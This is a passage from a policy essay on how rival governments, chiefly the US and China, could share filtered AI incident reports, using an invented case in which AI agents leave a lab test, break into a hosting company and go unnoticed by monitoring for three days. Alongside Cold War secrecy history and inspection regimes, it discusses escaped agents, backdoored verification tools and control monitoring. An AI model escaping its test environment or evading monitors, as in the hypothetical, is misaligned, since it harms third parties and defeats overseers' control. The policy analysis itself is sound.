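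Thurnherr expects her tiers to need frequent revision. For example, she worries that companies will stop volunteering information, but that concern matters less as governments gain powers to compel disclosure. California and the European Union have begun to compel it since she wrote.

She designed the scheme for a network of mostly friendly governments. Many items in the grey area become hard to share when the recipient is a rival. The scheme also considers benefits only at the start, with the question of whether sharing an item would be useful at all. A single yes to any later question blocks the item, even if sharing it might prevent many accidents.

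### Rating research areas by risk

Bucknall and colleagues sort areas of research instead of documents. They consider four risks of cooperating with a rival. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, or it might help the rival more than the sharer. It might also expose other national secrets. For example, a joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure might require that country to explain how the infrastructure works. Finally, a partner might use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

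| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

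Protocols are the safest information to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. They include companies' safety frameworks, common rules for reporting incidents, and standards for protecting model weights. The risks of cooperating on protocols are political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to gain an advantage.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming the claim doesn't improve the model, but inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware or security systems. A state that helped to build a checking device could also hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. To reduce this danger, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

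Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although partners who share the cluster would be more likely to notice. Software for running tests is an exception. Bucknall and colleagues think platforms such as Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, probably don't expose national secrets, and Thurnherr would share Inspect by default.

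Sharing evaluations could help the rival, partly by revealing testers' techniques and partly because a numerical score for a dangerous ability gives developers a target. Tests of biological or cyber abilities may draw on secret expertise, and joint testing could give the rival access to the model. Tests for bias or false statements avoid most of these problems.

No rating in the table is higher than moderate. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the authors often assumed that the partners would avoid the most sensitive topics. Governments can avoid those topics when planning a research project, but they have less choice after an accident. If AI agents have broken into a hosting company, for example, any useful report has to discuss hacking.

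### One incident report, item by item

The invented incident report shows how the two schemes work in practice. Neither was meant to sort the contents of a single document, so applying them to one takes some interpretation.

| Item | By Thurnherr's two questions | By the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the break-in | Share | Minimal risk |
| Harm to the hosting company and its customers | Share in outline, but withhold lists of vulnerable machines | May expose secrets about infrastructure |
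| Type of behaviour: agents left a test and attacked a real company | Withhold while the model is unreleased | Low risk if described in general terms |
| Model size | Withhold as proprietary | May help the rival plan a similar model |
| Prompt that the laboratory gave the agents | Case by case, or withhold if proprietary | May help the rival get more out of its own models |
| Exploit: working code that uses the flaw in the server software | Withhold | Little effect on AI progress, but a clear opening for harm |
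| Fix: the software patch, and the laboratory's improved monitoring | Share the patch, withhold the details of the monitoring | Low risk for the patch and for general monitoring methods |

The schemes disagree most clearly about the type of behaviour. The laboratory was testing an unreleased model, so the agents' behaviour is the kind of test result that Thurnherr would keep even from friendly governments. The four risks give much less reason for secrecy. A sentence saying that agents left a test and attacked a company reveals that the model can do this, but not how to build such a model. The receiving state also needs this information, because otherwise it can't tell that the intrusion came from an escaped AI system.

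They also differ over sharing information about the laboratory's repairs. Thurnherr worries that reports of security failures at AI companies will help people steal models, which is a reason not to explain how the monitoring failed or what the engineers changed. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together on evaluating systems for monitoring and controlling AI without the same risks as testing models directly. The two views are compatible if the report describes a general method, such as requiring a second system to approve every internet connection, and leaves out how this laboratory has set it up.

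The receiving state needs to know when the agents were active so that it can search its logs for signs of the break-in. It doesn't need to know when the laboratory noticed them, and giving both dates would reveal that the laboratory's monitoring had missed them for three days.

Whether a prompt is safe to share depends partly on who wrote it and whether it worked. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the United States and China share examples of prompts and outputs from people who have tried to misuse AI, along with their patterns of behaviour and the individuals or groups who may be involved. AI companies could use the examples to recognise similar attempts. Hass and Chan describe a narrower version in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that gives only categories of threat actor. In the invented case, the prompt came from the laboratory's own testers and may contain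 the techniques they use to bring out a model's full hacking ability. The receiving state would learn more from it about testing models than about catching criminals. A criminal's prompt can also be dangerous to share if it worked, because someone else could try it.

Neither scheme handles the exploit well. Both give good reasons to withhold the working code, but if officials did only that, the hospital group would still be running vulnerable software. They need to divide the item further, for example by telling the software's maker about the flaw at once, sending the receiving state the name of the affected software and the patch as soon as it is ready, and never sending the code. The schemes measure the danger of sharing but not the danger of staying silent, which may be greater in an emergency.

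Governments can agree on a definition of an incident and a blank reporting form at minimal risk under either scheme. But once a laboratory fills in the form, Thurnherr's scheme puts at least the detailed version in the most restricted tier. Two governments could therefore announce a common reporting format that their own rules stop them from using.

### How much to share with China

American proposals for sharing information with China range from discussing safety procedures to publishing research. In a January 2025 commentary, RAND recommended avoiding technical cooperation for now and instead exchanging views on how to manage risk, how to run a safety institute and where to set "red lines" for dangerous abilities. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China in these areas. All three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some form of incident reporting at the time.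 RAND concedes that better safety procedures might also encourage China to develop AI faster, but discussing them would be less likely to leak sensitive technical details than technical cooperation.

MacCarthy and Schonander almost reverse this order. They would start with a modest exchange of technical practices and leave red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust. The two proposals address different problems. RAND is concerned about giving away technical secrets, and talking about red lines reveals few of them. But governments may find it hard to agree on red lines because these could limit what each side may build.

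Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". The two governments would each improve safety for their own reasons, without making binding promises, and would tell each other about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. They would also share methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control, although Sheehan would move to a more general discussion if this proved too risky. He doesn't think the proposal requires trust. Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously might be lying, but in a long technical conversation it often becomes clear whether they have thought about it. The Americans would become more confident that their counterparts understand the problem, though not necessarily that they have good intentions.

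Knight and Singer try to set a firmer limit on sharing technical work. They would have the two countries share methods for testing models but not the results. The countries could discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, without revealing the tactics that work. They could also discuss how to run a laboratory study that uses harmless stand-ins to test whether AI helps people make dangerous substances. They could discuss content filters and restrictions on use because these sit outside the model, but not anything that required access to its inner workings.

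Their rule suits regular meetings better than emergencies. In the hypothetical case, the receiving state has little immediate use for advice on organising a red team. It needs to know what these particular agents did, but a strict version of the rule would count that as a result, which the rival state should withhold.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, recommends that both countries publish their latest research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment, and how to keep those systems under control. The Center argues that neither country gains a lasting advantage from keeping such research secret, because an uncontrolled system built by either would endanger both. It thinks the United States might sometimes benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese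 developers could build the methods into models that anyone can download, making them safer for American users too.

The Center limits this proposal to alignment and control and supports protecting other American technology. But the dual-use problem remains, since training from human feedback, RAND's first example, is itself an alignment method. To accept the proposal, a government would have to decide that the safety gains justified some help to its rival's capabilities, as in Sheehan's example of a model that becomes much safer and slightly more capable.

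Before the September talks, the Center also proposed that American officials give China a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. Chinese experts could then ask about anything a written report had left unclear. But taking questions would make it harder to protect secrets, because the American experts would have to decide on the spot what they could say, whereas they could check each sentence of a written report with colleagues.

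McGuire is much more sceptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology that would help it catch up. He led American policy on AI talks with China at the National Security Council under Biden, and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he put China eight months behind the United States and proposed tightening export controls to extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He would still hold talks, but only about safety, with export controls off the agenda. He expects China to accept real limits only if it sees American AI as a serious threat to its security and believes it can't catch up.

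McGuire and his critics agree that China will follow its own interests but disagree about what they are. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power and could lose control of the country if a rogue AI system caused chaos. The party probably worries more about a careless American laboratory than about its own companies, so it has good reason to want information about American safeguards. McGuire thinks Beijing cares more about closing the gap with the United States. The Shenzhen summit fits part of his case, since China promised closer cooperation on AI despite the tighter chip controls just before it. But neither government has published evidence that the pressure made Beijing more willing to accept limits.

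Chinese authors tend to see the controls themselves as an obstacle. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that Washington increasingly uses national security to decide who may have advanced technology. Her example is distillation, which she describes as a common technique with an unclear legal status. She says that American firms have also used it on one another, and that American officials and companies have turned it into a security issue. China-US Focus likewise describes a widespread belief in China that American talk of AI security hides an intention to contain the country's development. A Chinese official who believes this would probably distrust any scheme that screens items for whether they could help China build better AI.

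Other Chinese authors support limited cooperation. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, recommends small, separate projects that build working-level trust through repeated contact. His first steps would include safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that each country adopts in parallel, and limited technical exchanges between regulators and research institutions. He also wants any cooperation to leave room for economic development. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, thinks cooperation should aim to keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals without restricting either country's AI development. He would extend the work to other countries through the United Nations, because criminals could otherwise turn to whichever country had the weakest rules.

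Before the September talks, a post from China Central Television, the state broadcaster, listed what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the post called on both sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and on the United States to show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. In the invented case, both governments could probably agree that the flaw in the server software is a security threat and that the size of the model is a matter of competition. They would find it harder to classify the laboratory's monitoring methods, which could help prevent another escape but also help a rival run more powerful agents with greater confidence.

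## What can a rival work out from a summary?

Sorting schemes such as Thurnherr's classify an item by its contents, but a capable reader can learn more from a document than its authors intended. Suppose the releasing state in the invented case sends its rival a one-page summary of the break-in. The rival's researchers now know that an AI system can break into a commercial service unaided. They can guess how advanced the laboratory's models are, and another page six months later would help them guess how fast those models are improving. If the summary mentions a new way of training the agents, it also gives them a hint about what to try. They will also read it alongside everything else the laboratory and its government have released, and the combination may reveal something that no single document does.

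### Whether to search, and where

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a book chapter from the early Cold War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. He thought the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that it could be built. The government revealed this by using the bomb. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a guide to American secrecy rules, likewise counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first major release of atomic information.

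A summary can save a rival months of work without describing the method. Suppose a rival has eight equally promising research directions, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. Testing them one at a time would take 4.5 attempts on average, or 13.5 months. If a summary narrows the field to two directions, the average falls to 1.5 attempts, or 4.5 months, saving the rival nine months.

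| What the rival learns | Directions left | Average search |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight works | 8 | 13.5 months |
| One particular direction failed | 7 | 12 months |
| Which half of the field contains the answer | 4 | 7.5 months |
| Two directions, one of which works | 2 | 4.5 months |
| The direction that works | 1 | 3 months |

Learning from a summary only that one direction works doesn't shorten the rival's search, but it can change whether the rival searches at all. Suppose the rival had thought there was only a 30% chance that any of the eight directions would work. A failed search would take 24 months and a successful one would take 13.5 months on average, so the rival would expect to spend about 21 months searching. Since only three searches in ten would succeed, each success would take about 70 months of work. Once the rival knows that one direction works, a success takes an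 average of 13.5 months. If the rival thought the result was worth 30 months of work, it would start searching only after reading the summary.

The saving also depends on the rival's resources. With eight teams and enough computing power, it could test every direction at once and finish in three months even without a hint. The hint would save it the work of up to seven teams, but no time. A rival that is short of chips has to test directions one after another, so the same hint saves it more time.

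Cutting a long report to one page doesn't necessarily remove such hints. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that AI companies' secrets about training methods often take up only a few sentences, perhaps just one.

### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, a general summary of its most secret research, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that it was for engineers and scientists who could inform their fellow citizens. Officials also expected that releasing some information would make it easier to keep the rest secret, according to OSTI's *Smyth and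 Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Energy Department.

Smyth drew up the rule for what could go in with Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. As Quist records in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, each item had to pass at least one test in each of three groups:

- It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
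- Competent scientists already knew it, or they could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

(The list Quist prints has "or" before the last group, which would make the rule looser, but he describes the rule as requiring all three.) The report left out how to build the bomb itself.

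Smyth and Tolman recognised that the bomb's success had itself revealed information, so they allowed the release of anything scientists could guess once they knew the bomb worked. They also accepted that a single item might save a reader up to 15 person-years of work. But they tested each item separately, and the rule set no limit on the total, so twenty such items could save a rival 300 person-years.

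*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the project's spies, draws on the historian Michael Gordin to explain how the Soviet Union used the report. Soviet scientists used it as a guide to methods of separating isotopes to get uranium for a bomb, and as a checklist of problems to solve. It also served as a textbook for thousands of engineers and workers new to the field. The Soviets could see how large the American effort had been and which routes might work. The omissions hinted at which routes probably wouldn't work, and ruling out one direction saves six weeks in the search example.

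Groves concentrated on protecting the most advanced technical details. His critics in Washington thought that a general outline of the programme would save a rival more time, and Gordin considers them "more right than wrong". The critics seem right, at least about a rival that is still choosing between routes, because an outline can narrow its options from eight to two. The details of one method help only a rival that has already chosen that method.

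Spies supplied many of the details that Groves had kept out. They passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union, and two of them separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design wasn't American disinformation. Soviet scientists copied the design for their first bomb, tested in August 1949.

The historian David Holloway reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence, so the spies may have saved it two or three years. Gordin thinks they may have saved it no time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, but he agrees that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's view because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it calls his figure a subjective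 guess.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of the Smyth Report. The Soviet Union would presumably have read it even without spies, so any time the report saved would be in addition to Holloway's estimate of two or three years.

Gordin's point about checking also applies to summaries, since a rival has to consider that a hint might be a trick. But the rival can benefit without fully believing the hint. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer is one of the two directions in the summary. It tests those two first and turns to the other six only if both fail. Its search then takes 6.9 months on average, still about half of the original 13.5.

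### Silence and deletions

A government can also reveal information by publishing nothing. In early 1939 some American physicists realised that an atomic bomb might be possible and tried to keep basic results on nuclear fission out of the journals. Their first attempt failed, but by mid-1940 they had persuaded their colleagues to stop publishing them. The scientists did this voluntarily, and the US military said it had no interest in controlling the information.

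In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that the articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet scientists resume their research and start building a bomb. By the time the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, intelligence had confirmed that the Western project existed, so it is hard to know how much his letter achieved by itself.

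Flyorov was unusually well placed to notice the gap. He had helped to discover a new kind of fission in 1940, according to the Nuclear Museum, and knew what his foreign colleagues had been working on. He could learn something from their silence only because they had previously published freely.

A government that reports some AI incidents to a rival and withholds others can reveal information through what it leaves out. If it sends a notice every month but skips a month in which the rival has detected an unexplained intrusion, the rival will infer that the government is hiding something about the intrusion. The government can reduce this risk by settling the schedule and the topics before it has anything to hide.

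Deleting something after publication can be worse than leaving it in. The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that "poisoning" had almost prevented the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford from working. Poisoning happens when some of the products of fission absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The Princeton University Press edition, published a month later, omitted the sentence. Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version includes the sentence word for word, so they must have used more than one edition. Anyone comparing the editions would have seen which sentence the Americans had removed. The American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed the translation in 1948 and concluded that Soviet specialists had probably noticed the passages that Americans hoped they would miss.

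### Level, pace and the sum of many reports

A rival also wants to know how strong the other side is and how fast it is improving. In late 1945 a committee under Tolman sorted the Manhattan Project's information for release. It recommended releasing basic science with little military use immediately, but keeping production capacities, stocks of bomb material and the number of bombs secret until the threat of atomic war had fallen. Soviet generals could have used those figures to work out how many bombs the United States had and how soon it would have more, even though Soviet scientists couldn't have learned from them how to build one.

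The results of capability tests are a rough equivalent for AI. Toner argues that these results, and figures on how far AI systems have taken over AI research, overlap very little with companies' trade secrets. She thinks the public interest in both far outweighs the harm of letting competitors see them. This is a good answer to a company worried about its methods, but it is less reassuring between rival states, because a government could use the figures on automated research to forecast how quickly the other side's models will improve.

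Officials can reveal an unpublished total by releasing the smaller figures that add up to it. *Classification of Compilations of Information* cites a 1959 bulletin from the US Atomic Energy Commission about production and shipping records. Each record showed only a small quantity of material, but a reader with enough of them could calculate the programme's output. The US Defense Department had a similar problem with lists of research projects. Each title was harmless on its own, but together they showed where military research was heading. In 1978 an American appeals court compared intelligence gathering to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information".

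In the search example, suppose three summaries each rule out half of the eight directions, but in different ways. One reveals that the successful method needed no new data, another that it worked on small models, and the third that it changed only the last stage of training. Any one summary alone leaves four directions, which take 7.5 months to search. Together they can leave just one, which takes three months to test. An official who approved each summary separately would think the rival still had four directions to test.

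American officials have disagreed about whether to classify collections of unclassified items. A federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, allows it if the items together reveal a new relationship. *Classification of Compilations of Information* argues that this is usually futile, because an adversary can compile the same items itself. To keep secret what the items reveal together, officials have to withhold at least one of them. They should therefore judge each item as if its reader were an expert who knows everything already released.

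This advice is hard to follow for AI because so many organisations publish information about it. A federal official writing a summary for China would need to know what the laboratory had put in its safety documents, what California had published in its yearly findings and what allied testing institutes had said about the same model. China would only have to keep the documents and compare them.

### Reports about a model and outputs from it

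A summary gives a rival much less help with distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Each answer covers one request and adjusts the new model only slightly, so learning a broad skill such as programming takes good answers to a huge variety of problems. A report that the original model can write excellent software contains none of those answers.

The distillation campaigns that American companies disclosed in 2026 show how much material developers collect. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language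 models process. Google found a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts, which would amount to 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens by the same method.

For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its R1 model. It says that the Claude exchanges would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies, but by its own figures an equal share would be only about 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset. A 30-page filtered report might contain 20,000 tokens, so a rival would need about 320,000 such reports to match the R1 dataset. Even then, the reports would describe a model's behaviour rather than provide examples to copy.

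Full incident logs are much riskier. If 300 agents in the invented case each wrote 50 tokens a second during the three days before anyone noticed them, their logs would contain almost four billion tokens of a frontier model's reasoning and actions, more than in the campaign that Google detected. Officials would have good reason to remove most of the agents' writing from a report, even if that writing mentioned no secrets.

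It is less clear how much these campaigns helped the companies. CNAS argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so heavily in distillation unless it worked, and notes that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But CNAS concedes that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Toner thinks distillation helps at least somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She adds that it can't copy a whole model, because developers can use it only as one part of a longer training process.

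### When a lead of months matters

If a capable rival would soon reach the same results anyway, a government loses little by giving it a hint. Wiener expected competent scientists anywhere to build a bomb within a few years of learning that it was possible. In August 1946 the Manhattan Project's senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature" could not stay secret for long, and that even trying for a year or two would harm the country. Holloway's account of the Soviet programme fits this view. Soviet physicists could make good use of stolen information because they were already so advanced, which also means they could have managed without it. In February 1941, Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged the government to organise work on military uses of atomic energy, drawing on recent research papers, mostly published abroad.

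Secrecy can also slow the side that imposes it. Wiener recalled that three American wartime projects each had to solve the same type of equation, which he had already worked on, because secrecy kept their staff from consulting one another. He estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

A summary's value to a rival depends heavily on what the rival would learn without it. In the search example, suppose another laboratory is going to publish the successful method in five months. Without a summary, the rival would then have the answer after 4.75 months on average, because it sometimes succeeds at the first attempt and otherwise reads the publication. A summary that narrows the field to two directions reduces the average to four months. The summary therefore saves the rival about three weeks, compared with nine months if no publication were coming.

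How much a rival learns from a summary also depends on the kind of progress it describes. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that stolen ideas will matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that developers can reach far more powerful AI mainly by making current kinds of model larger. A shortage of chips would then hold the rival back, and knowing the methods wouldn't fix that. Practical skill, such as a senior researcher's sense of which problems are worth attempting, is also hard to pass on in a summary. Hints help a rival most when the leading laboratory has a simple idea that others could copy quickly.

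A lead of a few months can still be decisive if one side uses it to do something irreversible. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Stalin refused in 1948 to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. If the first Soviet test had come in 1951 or 1952, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

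Months would also matter more if AI progress sped up, as RAND noted. CNAS argues that AI systems may soon speed up the development of their successors, and cites MiniMax's claim that one of its models helped with its own training. A laboratory that reached this stage slightly before others could then widen its lead while they caught up to its earlier position.

A few weeks may be enough for a rival to find a software flaw from a summary. In the invented case, the releasing state names the vulnerable server software, which helps the hospital group's defenders but also shows the rival's hackers where to search. If the hackers need six weeks to find the flaw and companies in the releasing state need eight weeks to install the patch, those companies are exposed for two weeks. The releasing state could close that gap by giving its companies the patch at least two weeks before it names the software,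 but the hospital group would remain vulnerable while it waited.

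## How does filtered reporting work?

In the hypothetical case, the releasing state has to turn the laboratory's record of the break-in into a document it can send to warn its rival. That record might include millions of lines of logs, the engineers' notes and the agents' written reasoning. Officials who cut it down in an emergency, without agreed rules, will probably remove too much or too little. Intelligence agencies and arms inspectors do this kind of work often enough to have routines for it.

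### From the full record to the notice

The laboratory first gathers everything it has into one record. The government has to send a warning before the investigation ends, but its officials still need to see everything found so far. They need the original to check whether a shortened version is misleading, and they will need it again when questions arrive.

Next, the people who produced each item mark how sensitive it is. American intelligence agencies do this under *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. *ICD 710* requires authors to decide separately how secret an item is and who may receive it, and to choose the lowest secrecy level and the loosest distribution limits that are appropriate. Separating the two decisions is useful in the invented case, where the internet addresses that the agents used aren't very secret,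 since the hosting company has them in its own logs, but only network defenders need them.

Everyone also has to agree on what the marks mean. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, used two labels for restricted documents for years. In 1996, IAEA staff told the agency's governing board that nobody had ever defined the labels and that people interpreted them differently, according to a document McIntosh and Burr obtained and cited in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*.

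An editor then removes the sensitive details or makes them less precise, and a different official decides whether to release the result. That official should consider what the rival could work out by combining the notice with its other information, and whether the cuts have made the notice misleading. For example, "the laboratory's monitoring detected the agents and engineers shut them down" may be true, but it leaves out the fact that detection took three days.

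The government numbers each approved notice and sends it to a named office, which can then tell if one goes missing. Some material doesn't have to be sent. The IAEA's standard agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises. Inspectors read it there, and the state must keep it available in case they need to see it again.

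Follow-up questions can reveal what was removed from a report. Suppose the receiving state asks whether the agents escaped through the test network's email, its software updates or its clock. If the releasing state says "no" to the first two and declines to answer the third, it has revealed that they used the clock. The governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance which subjects are open to questions. The releasing state would then refuse every other question in the same words, even when the true answer was a harmless "no".

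Controlling how the recipient uses the notice is the weakest step. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lists nine permitted uses for information that companies share. One is training models to fix known safety gaps, so even a list limited to safety and security allows the recipient to use the information in developing models. Companies that break such an agreement risk losing the trust of firms they deal with regularly. A rival state has less to lose, and no court will enforce the terms against it. The releasing state can threaten to send less next time, but its best protection is to leave out anything whose misuse it couldn't tolerate.

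### Ways of removing detail

Deletion is the simplest method, but a visible gap can reveal information, as Soviet readers of the Smyth Report probably found. If a notice reads "the agents escaped through" followed by a short black bar, the recipient learns that the laboratory has found the escape route and that its name is short. Rewriting the sentence as "the agents escaped from a test network" gives away neither fact.

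Ranges hide an exact figure while giving a sense of scale. The IAEA similarly leaves out names. Its confidential yearly report on inspections said that "several states" had delayed inspectors or limited their work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Ranges can reveal too much when officials choose new ones each time. If one notice gives the number of agents as 200 to 400 and an update gives it as 350 to 500, the recipient can work out that there were 350 to 400. Both governments should therefore set the ranges before the first notice.

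Delay suits details that stop being sensitive before they stop being useful. A description of the laboratory's failed monitoring is less helpful to thieves once engineers have rebuilt the system, but other laboratories can still learn from it. The agents' internet addresses can stop being useful first. If the hospital group deletes its logs after 30 days, a list of addresses that arrives on day 45 is useless. Officials can also forget to release what they have delayed. In 1996 the IAEA's board decided to open most of its documents after two years, but McIntosh and Burr found that the agency had released very few by 2015.

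With a threshold, the recipient learns only whether a figure is above or below an agreed line. Two governments might agree to notify each other whenever an AI agent breaks into more than 100 machines. A recipient that trusted the sender to report could then take silence to mean that the sender knew of no intrusion that large. A sender could evade the rule by counting one intrusion into 180 machines as three separate incidents of 60, so the agreement would also have to define what counts as a single incident.

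A fixed form with few fields limits what even a careless official can reveal. If the form has six fields with four possible answers each, it allows only 4,096 (4⁶) different notices. Officials can work out in advance the most that any of these would reveal, which they can't do for free text. The IAEA's yearly conclusions work similarly. *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (Hiroshima Report, 2024) lists 46 countries for which the agency concluded only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Diplomats can't read much into the wording when dozens of countries get the same sentence. But a form can only describe the kinds of event its designers expected.

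### Intelligence tearlines

American intelligence agencies often need to pass a warning to people who are not allowed to see the report behind it. They write a releasable version called a tearline, because it traditionally sat below a line on the page where it could be torn off. Under ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), the agency that wrote the report does the filtering. That agency may leave out eight categories of information, including counterintelligence, covert action, anything that would identify a source, and material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions. The facts and judgements that remain must be consistent with the original.

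A tearline doesn't name its source, but it can still indicate how credible the source is. When agencies pass on an unevaluated threat against a target in the United States, they must label the source "potentially credible" if they have a basis for that judgement and "undetermined" if they lack enough information. They must also tell recipients if they later change their assessment of the source.

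An agency that wants a tearline must say who will read it and why, and may suggest wording. The report's author has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country's critical infrastructure. A refusal must include a reason, and the requester can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence. ODNI designed this procedure for American agencies with a common superior. Two rival states could copy the deadlines, but they have nobody to hear an appeal, and a truthful reason for a refusal might reveal a secret.

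### Nuclear and chemical inspection

Information about a country's nuclear programme passes through two filters. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs, and the country decides, within limits, what inspectors may see. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a country can request "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons. This might mean keeping inspectors away from certain equipment, but it mustn't stop them from establishing that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

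The agency's secretariat then filters what other governments learn. Its staff may give the board specific information about a country only as far as the agency's work requires. Under the standard agreement, the agency may publish summaries of the material it monitors only if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. According to FDD (2017), an American think tank, the agency produces a yearly implementation report with details of how it used its inspectors, and a separate statement for the public.

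The right to ask questions belongs mainly to the agency. It can require a country to clarify anything in its declarations, and must let the country explain an inconsistency before drawing a conclusion. Other countries can't demand the inspection file. Henry Sokolski, who runs an American nonproliferation centre, told McIntosh and Burr that he had seen an unpublished report showing how often surveillance cameras in one country were not working. A neighbour would want to know this when deciding whether to believe that the country had diverted nothing.

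The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, to routinely pass each member's initial and yearly declarations to the other members. A country can mark what it submits as confidential, and the head of the OPCW can also restrict information whose release would cause harm. During an inspection, the host may protect equipment unrelated to the treaty as long as it still shows that it is complying. The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

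Any member that doubts another can ask it for clarification, and the other country has ten days to reply. The OPCW may release information to the public if the country concerned consents, or if it is general information about how the treaty is working. If someone leaks confidential material, the head of the organisation must investigate and can punish staff. Members receive quite detailed declarations from countries they distrust, under rules they all accepted in advance. Ten days would be far too long to wait for a reply during a live AI intrusion, but it might be suitable for questions about the final report.

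### Missile-test telemetry

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used a different kind of filter: each country chose which of its own missile tests to share data from. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The two countries agreed to exchange recordings of this telemetry from equal numbers of tests, up to five a year each. The other side could raise problems in a joint commission, but it couldn't insist on a particular test.

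This choice gave the testing country a lot of control. Suppose it carries out ten tests in a year, two of which would worry its rival. If it picks the five to share, it can leave out both. If the rival picked five at random, it would get at least one of the worrying tests 78% of the time. The weakness did less damage than it might have because neither country depended on the recordings to check the treaty's limits, which applied to warheads, missiles, launchers and bombers.

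The telemetry exchange ended because of a wider quarrel. Perkovich recounts in *No Losers* that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The United States stopped supplying telemetry that June, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An exchange of AI incident reports could end just as abruptly, especially if it remained part of the US-China trade talks. If each government could choose which incidents to report, it would probably choose the least embarrassing ones. If they agreed on a reporting threshold in advance, leaving out an incident that met it would breach the agreement, but the other side would still have to discover the omission.

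### Telling an international body what a state won't publish

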